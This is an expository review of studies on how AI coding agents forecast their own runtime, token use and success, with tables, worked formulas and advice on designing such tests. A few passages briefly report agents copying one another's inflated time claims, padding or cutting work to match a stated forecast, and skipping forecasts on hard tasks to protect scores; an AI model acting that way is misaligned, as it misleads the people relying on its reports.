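Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code while Sol and Astra ran in Codex, so the harness could have caused the difference between Fable 5.1 and the other two. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko therefore ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks. They compared 98 runs for each combination of model and harness.

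| Model | Harness | Runs on time | Typical miss | Slope within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 | 0.78 |

The slope measures how strongly runtime rises with the requested time for the same task. Changing the model moved it by about 0.7 and changing the harness by about 0.15, so most of the difference comes from the model.

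The fall in Astra's on-time share overstates how much its timing worsened. All its misses in Claude Code were overruns, and most were small. The swapped runs also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers, and this probably accounts for part of the drop. Each of Astra's steps in those runs took a median of 25 seconds, which left little room to stop on time when the requested duration was 75 seconds. When the researchers sent 20 of Astra's Codex runs through OpenRouter, the number that finished on time fell from 12 to 7.

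### Human times, tool times and generation speed

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that agents may learn how long tools usually take from timestamped tool calls in their training data. This could help them forecast tasks where most of the time goes to running tests or training a model, but it would help much less on ProgramBench, where agents spent less than a fifth of their time waiting for tools.

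Agents' estimates may also depend on what they assume about their own generation speed, and an agent can overlook the time it spends reasoning. In one run, Fable 5.1 in Codex was asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, started counting from that reading, and answered after 15 minutes.

However, a wrong assumption about speed would mainly make forecasts wrong by a constant factor. If an agent assumes that it writes at a third of its real speed, its forecasts for work that is mostly writing will be about three times too long. Such an assumption could explain Sol's bias, as could starting from a human's time and adjusting it too little. But it can't explain why Fable 5.1 and Astra typically miss by a factor of 2.6 or more even though they have so little bias.

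The harness swap suggests that these errors also come from failing to predict how much text the agent will write. On the exam questions, Fable 5.1 wrote at the same speed in both harnesses, but it wrote a median of 1.6 times as many tokens in Codex. An agent that knew its speed would still have mispredicted the runtime unless it also foresaw the extra text. Sol's habit of stopping after thirty minutes causes the same problem, because a forecast has to predict when the agent will decide it is done.

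None of these experiments directly separates the possible causes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko propose testing whether agents estimate better when they know their generation speed. If agents mainly struggle to predict how much work they will do, knowing their speed should reduce a bias like Sol's but leave most of the scatter in their estimates.

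## Records from issue trackers and from agents in everyday use

If agents base their forecasts on how long a person would take, they need to know how long people take. Researchers can test this knowledge against records in issue trackers, the software in which teams list bugs and planned features. Some developers record both how long they expect a task to take and how long it took.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used such records to check a method that depends heavily on a model's estimates of how long tasks take people. Claude read 100,000 chat conversations and estimated how long the tasks in them would take with and without AI. By its estimates, the average task would take a person about 90 minutes without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time. If Claude misjudges how long a task takes without AI, its estimate of the saving will be wrong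 too. For example, if a task takes 18 minutes with AI and Claude estimates 90 minutes without it, the estimated saving is 80%, but if a person would need 45 minutes, the actual saving is 60%.

The check used 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with tracked time | Correlation on logarithmic scales |
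|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Claude's estimates rank the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' do, so Anthropic's description of them as only slightly worse is fair in that respect. On logarithmic scales, however, the developers' estimates explain 45% of the variation in tracked time, while Claude's explain 21%. The developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took, and some may also have adjusted their work to match their estimates. Claude made its estimates after the work was done, so they couldn't influence it, but Claude may have seen some of these public tasks in training.

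Claude tended to overestimate how long tasks would take. Its estimates were too long for short tasks but too short for long ones. Sorting tasks by their actual length can produce some of this pattern, but the pattern was much stronger for Claude than for the developers.

A model can do better when it is given a record of the finished work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) had GPT-5 read summaries of 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff, including the code changes, and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. For 34 sessions, staff had also made their own estimates. GPT-5's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.83 on logarithmic scales and were mostly higher. However, GPT-5 had summaries of the completed work, and its estimates were compared with people's estimates of the time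 needed without AI, not with measured times. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 is better than Claude at forecasting.

### Story points

Many software teams estimate in story points, which are relative units of effort. An eight-point task should need more work than a three-point one, but each team sets its own scale. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models could reproduce the points that teams had given to tasks in 16 software projects. They gave the models each task's title and description. They compared the models with neural networks trained on 80% of the data, using either the points themselves or judgements of which of two tasks had more points.

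| Estimator | Correlation with the team's points | Rank correlation | Correlation after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on points | 0.32 | 0.31 | – |
| Network trained on comparisons | 0.33 | 0.34 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Without any examples, DeepSeek and Kimi beat both trained networks on average. The other two models ranked tasks slightly better than the networks but matched the size of the differences less well. Five examples from across a project's scale helped all four models, whereas ten examples barely helped Claude with the developers' hours. Examples probably help more with points because they show what a particular team means by five points, while an hour is the same for every team.

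Project history can still matter more than general knowledge. On the Jira Software project, the network trained on points had a correlation of 0.53, while the four models, given no examples, had correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

Shetty and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two tasks had more points. All four did 3 to 11 percentage points worse than when the researchers compared the models' separate estimates for the two tasks. People, by contrast, generally find direct comparison easier than estimating each task separately.

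These results are weaker evidence about durations than the check against tracked time. The models were scored against the team's estimates, so a model that exactly repeated the team's underestimates would get a perfect score. Even the best average correlation, 0.45, explains only about a fifth of the variation in points. The researchers ran no statistical tests, and the dataset dates from 2018, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

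### From a person's time to an agent's

Models' estimates evidently reflect, to some extent, which tasks take people longer. That helps models forecast their own runs only if the same tasks also take agents longer. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with human times. Suppose, for illustration, that human times have a correlation of 0.5 with an agent's runtimes. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the estimates have a correlation of 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23 with the runtimes, which is little help in scheduling. Bai and colleagues found only a weak link between human time and the number of tokens agents used.

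Agents may also overestimate their own time partly because they overestimate how long people take. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes and an agent 3. If the agent thinks a person would need an hour and that it is four times as fast as a person, it will forecast 15 minutes, which is five times too long. It has overestimated the person's time by a factor of 2 and underestimated its own relative speed by a factor of 2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to be 20 times as fast as people, but that ratio would be smaller if its estimates of human time were too high, as Claude's tended to be.

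An agent could also forecast its own runs well without knowing anything about human times, if it had a record of similar runs.

### One night of agent work

*My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features for an iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. For each feature, an agent wrote a plan, built the feature, and used tests and a screen recording to show that it worked. Two other models reviewed the change, and the agent fixed the problems they found. Afterwards, an analysis agent used timestamps in the session records to sort every second by activity.

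| Activity | Minutes | Share of the night |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the app's user interface | 292 | 33% |
| Checks and recordings in the phone simulator | 287 | 33% |
| Model thinking and writing | 227 | 26% |
| Waiting for code review | 47 | 5% |
| Unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) | 13 | 1% |
| Manager agent | 9 | 1% |
| Builds | 8 | 1% |

The analysis agent estimated that it had put about 10% of the time in the wrong category, mostly by confusing interface tests with simulator checks. That wouldn't change the main result, which is that the agents spent most of the night waiting for tools. A model that wrote twice as fast would have shortened the night's work by only about 13%. Some of the waiting was for reviews by other models, Claude Opus and GPT.

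An agent forecasting this work would therefore have gained little from knowing how fast it writes code. It would also have needed to predict how often it would run the tests. The agents ran the full interface suite 20 times, taking 6 to 15 minutes each time, and ran parts of it another 191 times. Fixing problems after review took a third of the night, with each feature taking between 6 and 83 minutes, and an agent would have had to foresee those problems before it wrote the code.

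Most features nevertheless took similar amounts of time. The median was 64 minutes, and forecasting that for all 11 would have given a typical miss of 1.4, much better than the 2.6 or more for agents on the 222 mixed tasks. But that forecast relies on hindsight, and the features covered a narrow range of work. The forecast would also have underestimated the whole night's time by about 19%, mainly because one feature, which was really eight small items grouped together, took 241 minutes.

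The analysis agent also forecast that building two features at once would double the number finished in a night, and that other changes would cut 30 to 40 minutes from the average of 80 minutes per feature. If both forecasts had been right, the agents would have finished three to four times as many features in a night of the same length. Blahunka reports that they finished twice as many. The forecasts may have been too optimistic, but a shorter night or harder features could also explain the difference.

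### Tests, start-up and queues

The model's share of the time varies widely between tasks. On ProgramBench, agents spent more than 80% of their time thinking and writing, about three times the share in Blahunka's log. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on software problems with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash. The models' work took 40% to 45% of the total time. After startup, tools took between 0% and 86% of the time, depending on the task. Tests took more time than any other kind of shell command.

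Starting the agent and its isolated workspace took another 31% to 48% of the total. A timer that includes this start-up would show 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as one that starts once the agent is running. A forecast that matches the shorter time could therefore be far too low for the longer one.

The agents also ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs. When Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

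Other agents on the same machine can add delays unrelated to the task. *Metal Sandbox* (2026) measured 16 sessions on four Apple computers, with four agents sharing each computer. The average session lasted 45.1 minutes, of which the agent spent 21.0 waiting for its commands to start. An agent can't predict this wait from the task's description, though its harness could show it the length of the queue.

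These logs show where the time went, but not how much of it faster tools would save, because an agent might use the spare time to run more tests. *CodeReel* (2026) tested this with agents that write code to make videos. It paired sessions that had the same model, topic and scripted user, and gave one session in each pair a faster way to render the video. In Codex, the faster method cut the total wait by 32%. Sessions also ended sooner, so the agents didn't use up all the time saved. A forecast based on runs with the slower method would have been too long, even though the model and task were the same.

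### Time claims in the AI Village

The AI Village is a project in which agents have worked together on computer tasks since April 2025. When timestamps were available, the agents accurately told one another how long work had taken. But across 6,070 logged pauses, in which agents chose to stay idle, the typical gap between estimated and real time more than doubled. This may be because an idle agent writes nothing, so it can't judge the time from how much has happened.

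Agents also seemed to copy each other's figures. After an agent acknowledged another's estimate, its next estimate was within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Once, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it. That error was small, but if a larger one spread the same way, a manager agent that treated the three reports as independent would be far too confident in the wrong figure.

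This evidence is thin. Agents that work together may agree because they have read the same timestamps, and nobody randomly assigned them to see each other's estimates. The analysis, published in August 2026, mostly concerns time that has already passed and gives little detail about its method. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko left it out of their October paper.

### What everyday records leave out

Users have reported individual errors far larger than the average error in any of the tests. In one case, Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took a day. In another, an agent estimated six to eight hours for a phase of work and finished it in about ten minutes, an error of roughly 40 times. These are single cases, and people are more likely to write about large errors than small ones. The agent may also have been estimating how long a human developer would take, in which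 case its estimate would be a poor guide to its own runtime but not a failed attempt to predict it.

Ordinary logs may contain few forecasts. According to a published copy, *Claude Code System Prompt*, the prompt in Anthropic's harness included an instruction to give implementation steps "without time estimates". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes replacing some of the prompt's strict rules with more room for judgement, so this instruction may no longer apply. In logs from when it did, most forecasts would be ones that users had asked for, perhaps because they were already worried about the time.

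A forecast can also go unchecked because it leads the user to cancel the work. Users describe agents that finish one phase in minutes, say the next will take weeks, and stop to ask whether to continue. If the user says no, the log has a forecast but no runtime. The worst overestimates may therefore be the ones most often missing from comparisons of forecasts with actual runtimes.

Leaving out failed runs distorts the record too. Suppose an agent forecasts 20 minutes for each of ten tasks, finishes five in 10 minutes, and gives up on the other five after 40. The bias factor is 2 for the successful runs alone but 1 for all ten. The distortion can also go the other way. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026) notes that an agent that fails early can look fast. Even deciding which runs failed is hard. In METR's analysis, GPT-5 tended to assume success when a user left a session without complaining.

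The people in these records chose which jobs to give to agents and how to run them. The person at METR with the largest estimated time saving (about 13x) also ran the most agents at once, at least 2.3 on average. Running several agents may save time, or that person may have had work that was easy to divide. Blahunka changed six things before the next run, so we can't tell from its results which changes helped.

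A company that runs agents for many customers could avoid some of these problems by asking the agents for a forecast before a random sample of tasks and recording every outcome. None of these studies includes a large dataset of that kind from an AI laboratory. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko have published run data with forecasts, but they chose the tasks and removed the time limits, and no user was present to interrupt the agents.

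## Which remedies for human estimates carry over to agents

Managers who expect their staff to run late often add a margin to every estimate. Doing this with agents would make their time forecasts worse, because most are already too long. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adding 50% to every forecast would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's typical miss from 3.8 to about 5.1, and Fable 5.1's from 2.6 to about 2.9. Token forecasts tend to be too low, so a margin would improve most of them.

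A remedy that shifts every estimate in the same direction works only if someone already knows whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. With agents, that depends on both the model and the quantity being estimated. OLMo3-7B mostly underestimated its running time while GPT-5 overestimated its own, and Opus 5 underrated its finished programs while Sol overrated its own. A record of past forecasts and outcomes helps in all these cases because it shows the direction and size of the error. This suggests copying the human remedies that use records and being wary of those that only make people more cautious.

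The argument against blanket caution holds up well, but records help less than it implies. They can remove a bias shared by all the forecasts, but much of an agent's error varies randomly from task to task, and a record loses its value when the model or the harness changes.

### A forecast from ten past runs

Reference class forecasting helps people because their plans leave out the delays that similar projects ran into. It needs a set of comparable finished cases, which many companies lack. An agent's harness can build this set automatically by saving the start and end times of every run.

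Suppose an agent has fixed ten similar bugs, and its log shows they took 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 22 and 60 minutes. The agent guesses that the next one will take 15 minutes. That is close to the mean of 14.6 minutes, which the 60-minute run pulls up, but it looks too high for a typical run, since the median is 8.5 minutes and eight of the ten runs took less than 15. A programmer should use the median to decide whether to wait for one fix and the mean to budget time for a hundred.

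Eight of the ten runs took between 5 and 22 minutes, but the chance that the next run falls in that range is 64%, not 80%. Ten past runs divide the scale into eleven gaps, counting the two open ends, and a new run of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of them. Only seven of those gaps lie between 5 and 22 minutes. Even the whole range from 4 to 60 minutes has only an 82% chance of containing the next run.

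The guess of 15 minutes may still say something about this particular bug. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure would move it part of the way towards the class average, but this assumes that the guesses aren't biased. If an agent habitually guesses too high, its guess should instead be compared with its usual guess for such bugs, so the log has to store the guesses too. Suppose the agent usually guesses 20 minutes. A guess of 15 then suggests that this bug is easier than most, and the forecast should be below the median:

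corrected forecast = 8.5 × (15/20)^0.4 = 7.6 minutes

The exponent measures how strongly past runtimes rose with the agent's guesses, and 0.4 is only an example. If the agent usually guesses 10 minutes, the same guess of 15 minutes gives 8.5 × (15/10)^0.4, or about 10 minutes. A user who knew only the past runtimes couldn't tell whether to adjust up or down.

### Choosing the runs and keeping them current

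The forecast depends on which runs count as similar. "All coding tasks" may include hundreds of runs but mixes typo fixes with database migrations, while "login bugs in this project" may include only three. The class of similar runs should be defined only by features known before a run starts, such as the project, the kind of request, the model and its reasoning setting. If the 60-minute run involved a broken test server, it should stay in the class, because nobody can rule out the same problem in the next run beforehand. Failed runs should also be included if the forecast is for how long the agent will be busy.

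Changing the harness can immediately make the log misleading. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped harnesses, Fable 5.1 took 9 to 13 minutes on some command-line jobs in Claude Code and 21 to 51 minutes on the same jobs in Codex, although the instructions asked for only 4 or 5 minutes each time. As Garikaparthi notes, some vendors also offer one model at several speeds, so two runs with the same model name may not be comparable.

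Some of the record can still be used after the model's speed changes if the log separates the model's time from the time spent waiting for tools. If the model became twice as fast, an 8.5-minute run that was 80% thinking and writing would take 5.1 minutes. If the model's share was only 26%, as in Blahunka's night of app development, the run would still take 7.4 minutes. Switching to a different model is harder to adjust for, because the new model may do a different amount of work.

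The two studies of runtime forecasts did not show agents their past runs, so reference class forecasting is untested for runtime. For tokens, the closest evidence comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who compared agents' forecasts with the median of past runs on the same benchmark, the simplest form of reference class forecasting. In all 24 combinations of four task sets and six models, the forecasts agents made before the run had average errors 12% to 30% smaller than the median's.

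This is evidence against replacing an agent's forecast with a class median, at least when the class is as broad as a whole benchmark and the agent has inspected the task. The comparison didn't test using the record to adjust the agent's forecast. Such adjustments have worked for forecasts of success, in Kaddour and colleagues' rescaling and Zhang and colleagues' use of similar past tasks.

### Remedies that change the question

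Most other remedies change what the forecaster is asked or has to think about. The runtime studies tested few of them, so much of the evidence below comes from forecasts of token use or task success.

| Remedy | Usual effect on people | What an agent needs | Closest evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted recall | Longer forecasts, if people link the past to the task | Stored logs | Agents can read past durations accurately; use in forecasts untested |
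| Unpacking | Longer forecasts | A list of steps or claims | Better calibrated judgements of finished work; untested for minutes |
| Removing anchors | Depends on the anchor | A question without sample numbers | Token forecasts got worse |
| Asking about another agent | Longer forecasts | A change of wording | Slightly longer time forecasts |
| Combining estimates | Less scatter | Forecasters with different errors | Models shared errors about success; untested for minutes |
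| Feedback | Little improvement in stated uncertainty | Past results in its context | Some models chose jobs better; untested for minutes |
| Looking for failure | Longer forecasts, if the story is detailed | A prompt to search for faults | Lower confidence in patches; untested for minutes |

Prompted recall works differently for agents because a new session normally starts without any memory of earlier ones. If asked how long similar jobs usually take it, an agent can only guess unless it has a log. A log would let it look up the real times, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents did for their finished runs. But the agent might then ignore the log when it makes its forecast, as the tutorial students did with their memories. The harness can prevent this by applying the correction itself after the agent answers.

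Unpacking a task into its steps tends to raise time estimates, so it would probably make forecasts worse for an agent that already overestimates how long it will take. The method is better suited to forecasting success, because agents usually overestimate their chance of success, and multiplying the chances of many steps lowers that forecast. King and colleagues multiplied step probabilities in this way, but only for finished runs.

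Removing an anchor can make forecasts worse, as happened with token forecasts when Bai and colleagues took out their worked example. A number from past runs could also be a helpful anchor. None of these studies tested the kind of anchor that misleads software estimators, such as a user's question about whether a job can be done in five minutes.

Fable 5 and Sol gave slightly longer time forecasts when asked about another agent instead of themselves, which is the wrong direction for agents that already overestimate. Asking about another agent doesn't seem to help much with estimates of success either, since the separate agents that judged the work in Kaddour and colleagues' study were still far too confident.

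Averaging several forecasts helps to the extent that their errors differ. If three forecasts are equally inaccurate and their errors are independent, averaging reduces the error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. The three agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main test all tended to overestimate, so averaging across them would not remove that bias. Asking one model several times might remove some noise. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each model three times per program but did not report whether the average was more accurate than a single answer.

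Feedback may work better on agents than on software developers, since it made several models more selective in Barkan and colleagues' job experiment. Those models could see their earlier results at every decision, so a harness would have to supply the results again in each new session. Looking for ways a task could fail is a suitable remedy for forecasts of success, which adversarial review lowered, but it would tend to lengthen time forecasts that are already too long.

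### Human task length as a base rate for success

A user without a log can still get a base rate for success from METR's time horizons, because they relate an agent's success rate to how long a task takes a person. The curve behind them, which *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also uses, can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the formula gives an 80% chance for a 30-minute task, 50% for a two-hour task and 20% for an eight-hour task, so an agent should have a good reason to forecast 95% for the eight-hour task.

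Nguyen and Fithian checked how well this kind of curve fits METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). They let difficulty rise along a flexible curve with the time tasks take humans, instead of along a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and followed close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore has about the same chance of success on a typical 25-minute task as on a typical 3-minute one, whereas the original formula predicts a clear difference.

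Both new statistical models had better average scores than the standard approach on all 12 measures calculated from held-out tasks. Much of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models in the data, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat region matters little to someone using a current agent.

A more serious limitation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the standard curve described each task correctly and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed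 results on the rest.

For those tasks, a forecast of 50% would be well calibrated but wouldn't show which ones GPT-5 could do. The result of one earlier attempt would be much more informative. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its chance of succeeding on a second attempt is 83% after a success and 17% after a failure. Someone who assumes every attempt has a 50% chance and keeps restarting a failed task will wait much longer than expected.

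The user also has to supply the time a skilled person new to the project would need, since that is what METR's figures measure. A maintainer who could fix a bug in 30 minutes may therefore need to enter several hours. Using a model to estimate the human time would add more error. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it had added no new models to its page since May 2026. The base rate is therefore more useful for catching an implausible forecast than for replacing the agent's own results.

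### Statistical predictors that watch the run

Software can also learn from logs without asking the agent for an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues built TokenCast, which forecasts token use with gradient-boosted decision trees. This method adds up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks and used separate tasks for training, tuning, calibration and testing.

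TokenCast makes its first forecast from the task's text and length. After each request, it updates the forecast with the number of tokens used so far, the items left on the agent's to-do list and how long the agent has gone without progress. It divides the run into stretches and allows for the tokens used in later stretches to reread earlier ones.

Before a run, TokenCast was no more accurate overall than the agent's own forecast. The agent was more accurate in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task set and TokenCast in the other 11, with nearly equal errors on average. TokenCast was much more useful once the work had begun, when it beat every other method in all 24 combinations. For GPT-5.4 on software problems, its estimates of the remaining tokens were off by 80,000 on average, compared with 126,000 for the agent's.

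TokenCast's ranges were also better calibrated. It first predicts a low and a high figure, then checks them on tasks it hasn't trained on and widens the range according to how far the actual values fell outside it. The table compares its 90% ranges with the agents' own on tasks that GPT-5.4 repeated many times.

| Forecast | Coverage | Average width in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TokenCast, before the run | 82% | 753,000 |
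| Agent, before the run | 53% | 354,000 |
| TokenCast, during the run | 91% | 379,000 |
| Agent, during the run | 77% | 232,000 |

TokenCast's ranges are wider, but they do better on a score that penalises both width and misses. The comparison favours TokenCast, however, because only its ranges were corrected using past results. Widening the agents' ranges in the same way might close much of the gap, and this would be easy to test.

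TokenCast also statistically tests unpacking and combining. Before the run, predicting the total directly worked better than adding up predicted stretches, with an error 0.82 times that of the past median, compared with 0.87. Once requests had finished, adding up stretches worked better, at 0.66 compared with 0.72. Dividing a task into parts evidently helps more when some of the parts are already known. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error further, to 0.64, because the methods made partly different mistakes.

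Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 software runs to see how many tokens the forecasts could save. A stopping rule based on TokenCast used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget, while letting the same share of runs finish. They did not measure whether those runs had solved the problem, so some of the tokens may have been used to complete bad patches.

The predictor is less accurate on runs that differ from those in its log. When TokenCast learned from runs in one harness and forecast runs in another, the errors in its pre-run forecasts were 4% larger than those from using the new harness's median as the forecast. Training on the new harness made them 17% smaller. On an unfamiliar type of task, the errors in its mid-run forecasts were 47% larger than those in the agents' own forecasts, but adding 20 tasks of the new type made them 15% smaller. A user who changes the setup therefore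 needs to collect a few dozen runs before trusting the predictor again.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Past outcomes can also change the model itself. In October 2026, Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task it was working on. The main test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. In each round of training, the model made six attempts at each of four tasks. Every step then earned a reward based on the final outcome:

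reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

This is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, and the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. A control version was rewarded for completing tasks and for giving its confidence in the right format, but not for the accuracy of that confidence. The table covers four versions trained on outcomes, with slightly different rewards.

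| Version | Calibration error, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success among the 10% most confident early steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.42 | 0.69 | 49% |
| Format only | 0.43 | 0.71 | 47% |
| Trained on outcomes | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.74 to 0.79 | 56% to 66% |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. The model completed about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts, because failed attempts went on longer. Training lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The trained versions scored 0.044 to 0.054, so some of them did no better than that constant forecast.

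The AUROC results are better evidence that the model learned something about individual tasks. At the first step, before the game had responded to any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. The length of the run can't explain this rise, though it can explain much of the apparent skill at later steps. In a separate test on recorded runs from three environments, a simple predictor that knew only the step number and the length of the model's output beat the trained model in two of them.

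The model got measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task only in the early steps of TextWorld, another text game. In ALFWorld, its better forecasts didn't help a user decide which tasks to attempt. After training, attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence succeeded 35% to 36% of the time, compared with 36% before training.

A timer could supply the correct answers for training forecasts of minutes in the same way, but Hathidara trained only forecasts of success. A model trained on its own runtimes would need retraining whenever its speed or harness changed. It might also need retraining for new kinds of work, since Lin and colleagues' token forecasts carried over poorly from one environment to another.

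## How to design a test of an agent's forecasts

Most of the tests described so far scored one quantity, such as minutes, tokens or success. A user waiting for a bug fix cares whether a working fix will arrive soon enough, which depends on both time and success. A test of forecasts about this needs rules for timing, failures and scoring. Researchers should settle the rules before the runs start, because changing one afterwards can change which agent looks best.

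### Decide what the clock measures

An agent may have a correct patch long before it stops. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 439 cases in which a coding agent's own test had just passed for the first time. When asked whether to submit, the agent said yes in 6% to 7% of them. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch already passed the hidden tests. A forecast of ten minutes could therefore be accurate for when a correct patch exists but too short for when the user receives it.

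The user needs the second time, so the clock should run from when the task is delivered until the session ends. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did this with a timer outside the agent's container. Researchers can also find the first time if they save copies of the work along the way.

The test should also record how fast the model was running, so that a slow server doesn't count as a bad forecast. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) divides an agent's time into the delay before the first token, the time to write the rest, and tool time. For a run with many requests, that gives

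time = requests × delay + output tokens / speed + tool time

Suppose an agent makes 40 requests with a 2-second delay each, writes 24,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, and waits 120 seconds for tools. The run takes 500 seconds. If the server is busy and the writing speed halves, the same work takes 800 seconds. Recording the parts separately lets a researcher see that the agent did the amount of work it expected to do.

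It also helps to ask for the number of requests as well as the minutes, because model and tool speeds change with the load. *JS²* (2026), a system for scheduling agents' requests, forecasts the steps an agent has left instead of the time for this reason. When a test compares several agents, they should take turns in random order, or one may run when the load is low and another when it is high.

### Keep the forecast away from the work

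An agent that gives a forecast before starting work can make the forecast come true. It can stop early to meet a short forecast, or wait to meet a long one, as Astra sometimes did when asked to work for a set time. Collecting the forecast in a separate session prevents this.

The forecasting session should use the same model, harness and reasoning setting as the working session, and the question should contain no sample numbers that could anchor the forecast. If the forecasting agent is allowed to inspect the files, the working agent needs a fresh copy of them.

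Nobody knows how much a stated forecast changes an agent's runtime. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted how well an algorithm would score before testing it, and a version without this step did just as well. But that experiment concerned scores, not runtime. Researchers could measure the effect on runtime by asking a random half of the working agents for a forecast at the start.

A test also needs a rule for missing forecasts. Fable 5.1, for example, gave no number for 6 of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's 222 tasks. If researchers drop such tasks, an agent can improve its score by refusing to forecast the hard ones. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, gives a missing forecast the lowest possible score.

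### Run each task several times

Even a perfect forecaster can't predict the random differences between runs. Suppose the logarithm of an agent's runtime varies between runs of one task in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who knows the task's median exactly will still have a typical miss of

e^(0.4 × √(2/π)) = 1.38

Multiplying a standard deviation by √(2/π), about 0.8, gives the average distance from the middle. Without repeated runs, a researcher can't tell whether a typical miss of 1.4 is poor or nearly as good as possible.

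In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured this noise for cost. The model Kimi K3 ran 15 times on each combination of five software problems, 12 versions of the instructions and three reasoning settings, for a total of 2,700 runs. Within a combination, the logarithm of the cost typically had a standard deviation of 0.29, which implies that forecasts would typically miss by a factor of at least 1.26. More detailed instructions did not reduce the noise. There is much less evidence for runtime, but the logarithm of runtime had a standard deviation of 0.31 across the three runs of one task that Zheng and colleagues timed.

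If 0.4 is about right for longer tasks too, noise explains very little of the agents' errors in forecasting minutes. Removing it would only lower Fable 5.1's typical miss from 2.6 to about 2.5.

### Count failed and interrupted runs

Some runs fail because of the agent and others because of the provider. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make existing programs run faster, counts wrong output, running out of memory and timeouts as the agent's failures. When the connection to the model fails, a new or continued run replaces the failed one. Eight of its agents had 768 scored runs and another 215 that ended in connection failures. Scores played no part in choosing which runs to count, which prevented anyone from selecting only the lucky runs.

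That rule is fair for scores but can distort times, because a long run is more likely than a short one to hit a connection failure. If the connection has a 1% chance of failing each minute, a 10-minute run has a 90% chance of finishing and a 100-minute run only 37%. Researchers who restart every broken run until one finishes will therefore collect too many short runs. Continuing a broken run instead can let it exceed the time limit. In *Accelerate Bench*, a continued run got a fresh eight-hour limit, and 10 of 91 such runs in an earlier count took more than eight hours in total.

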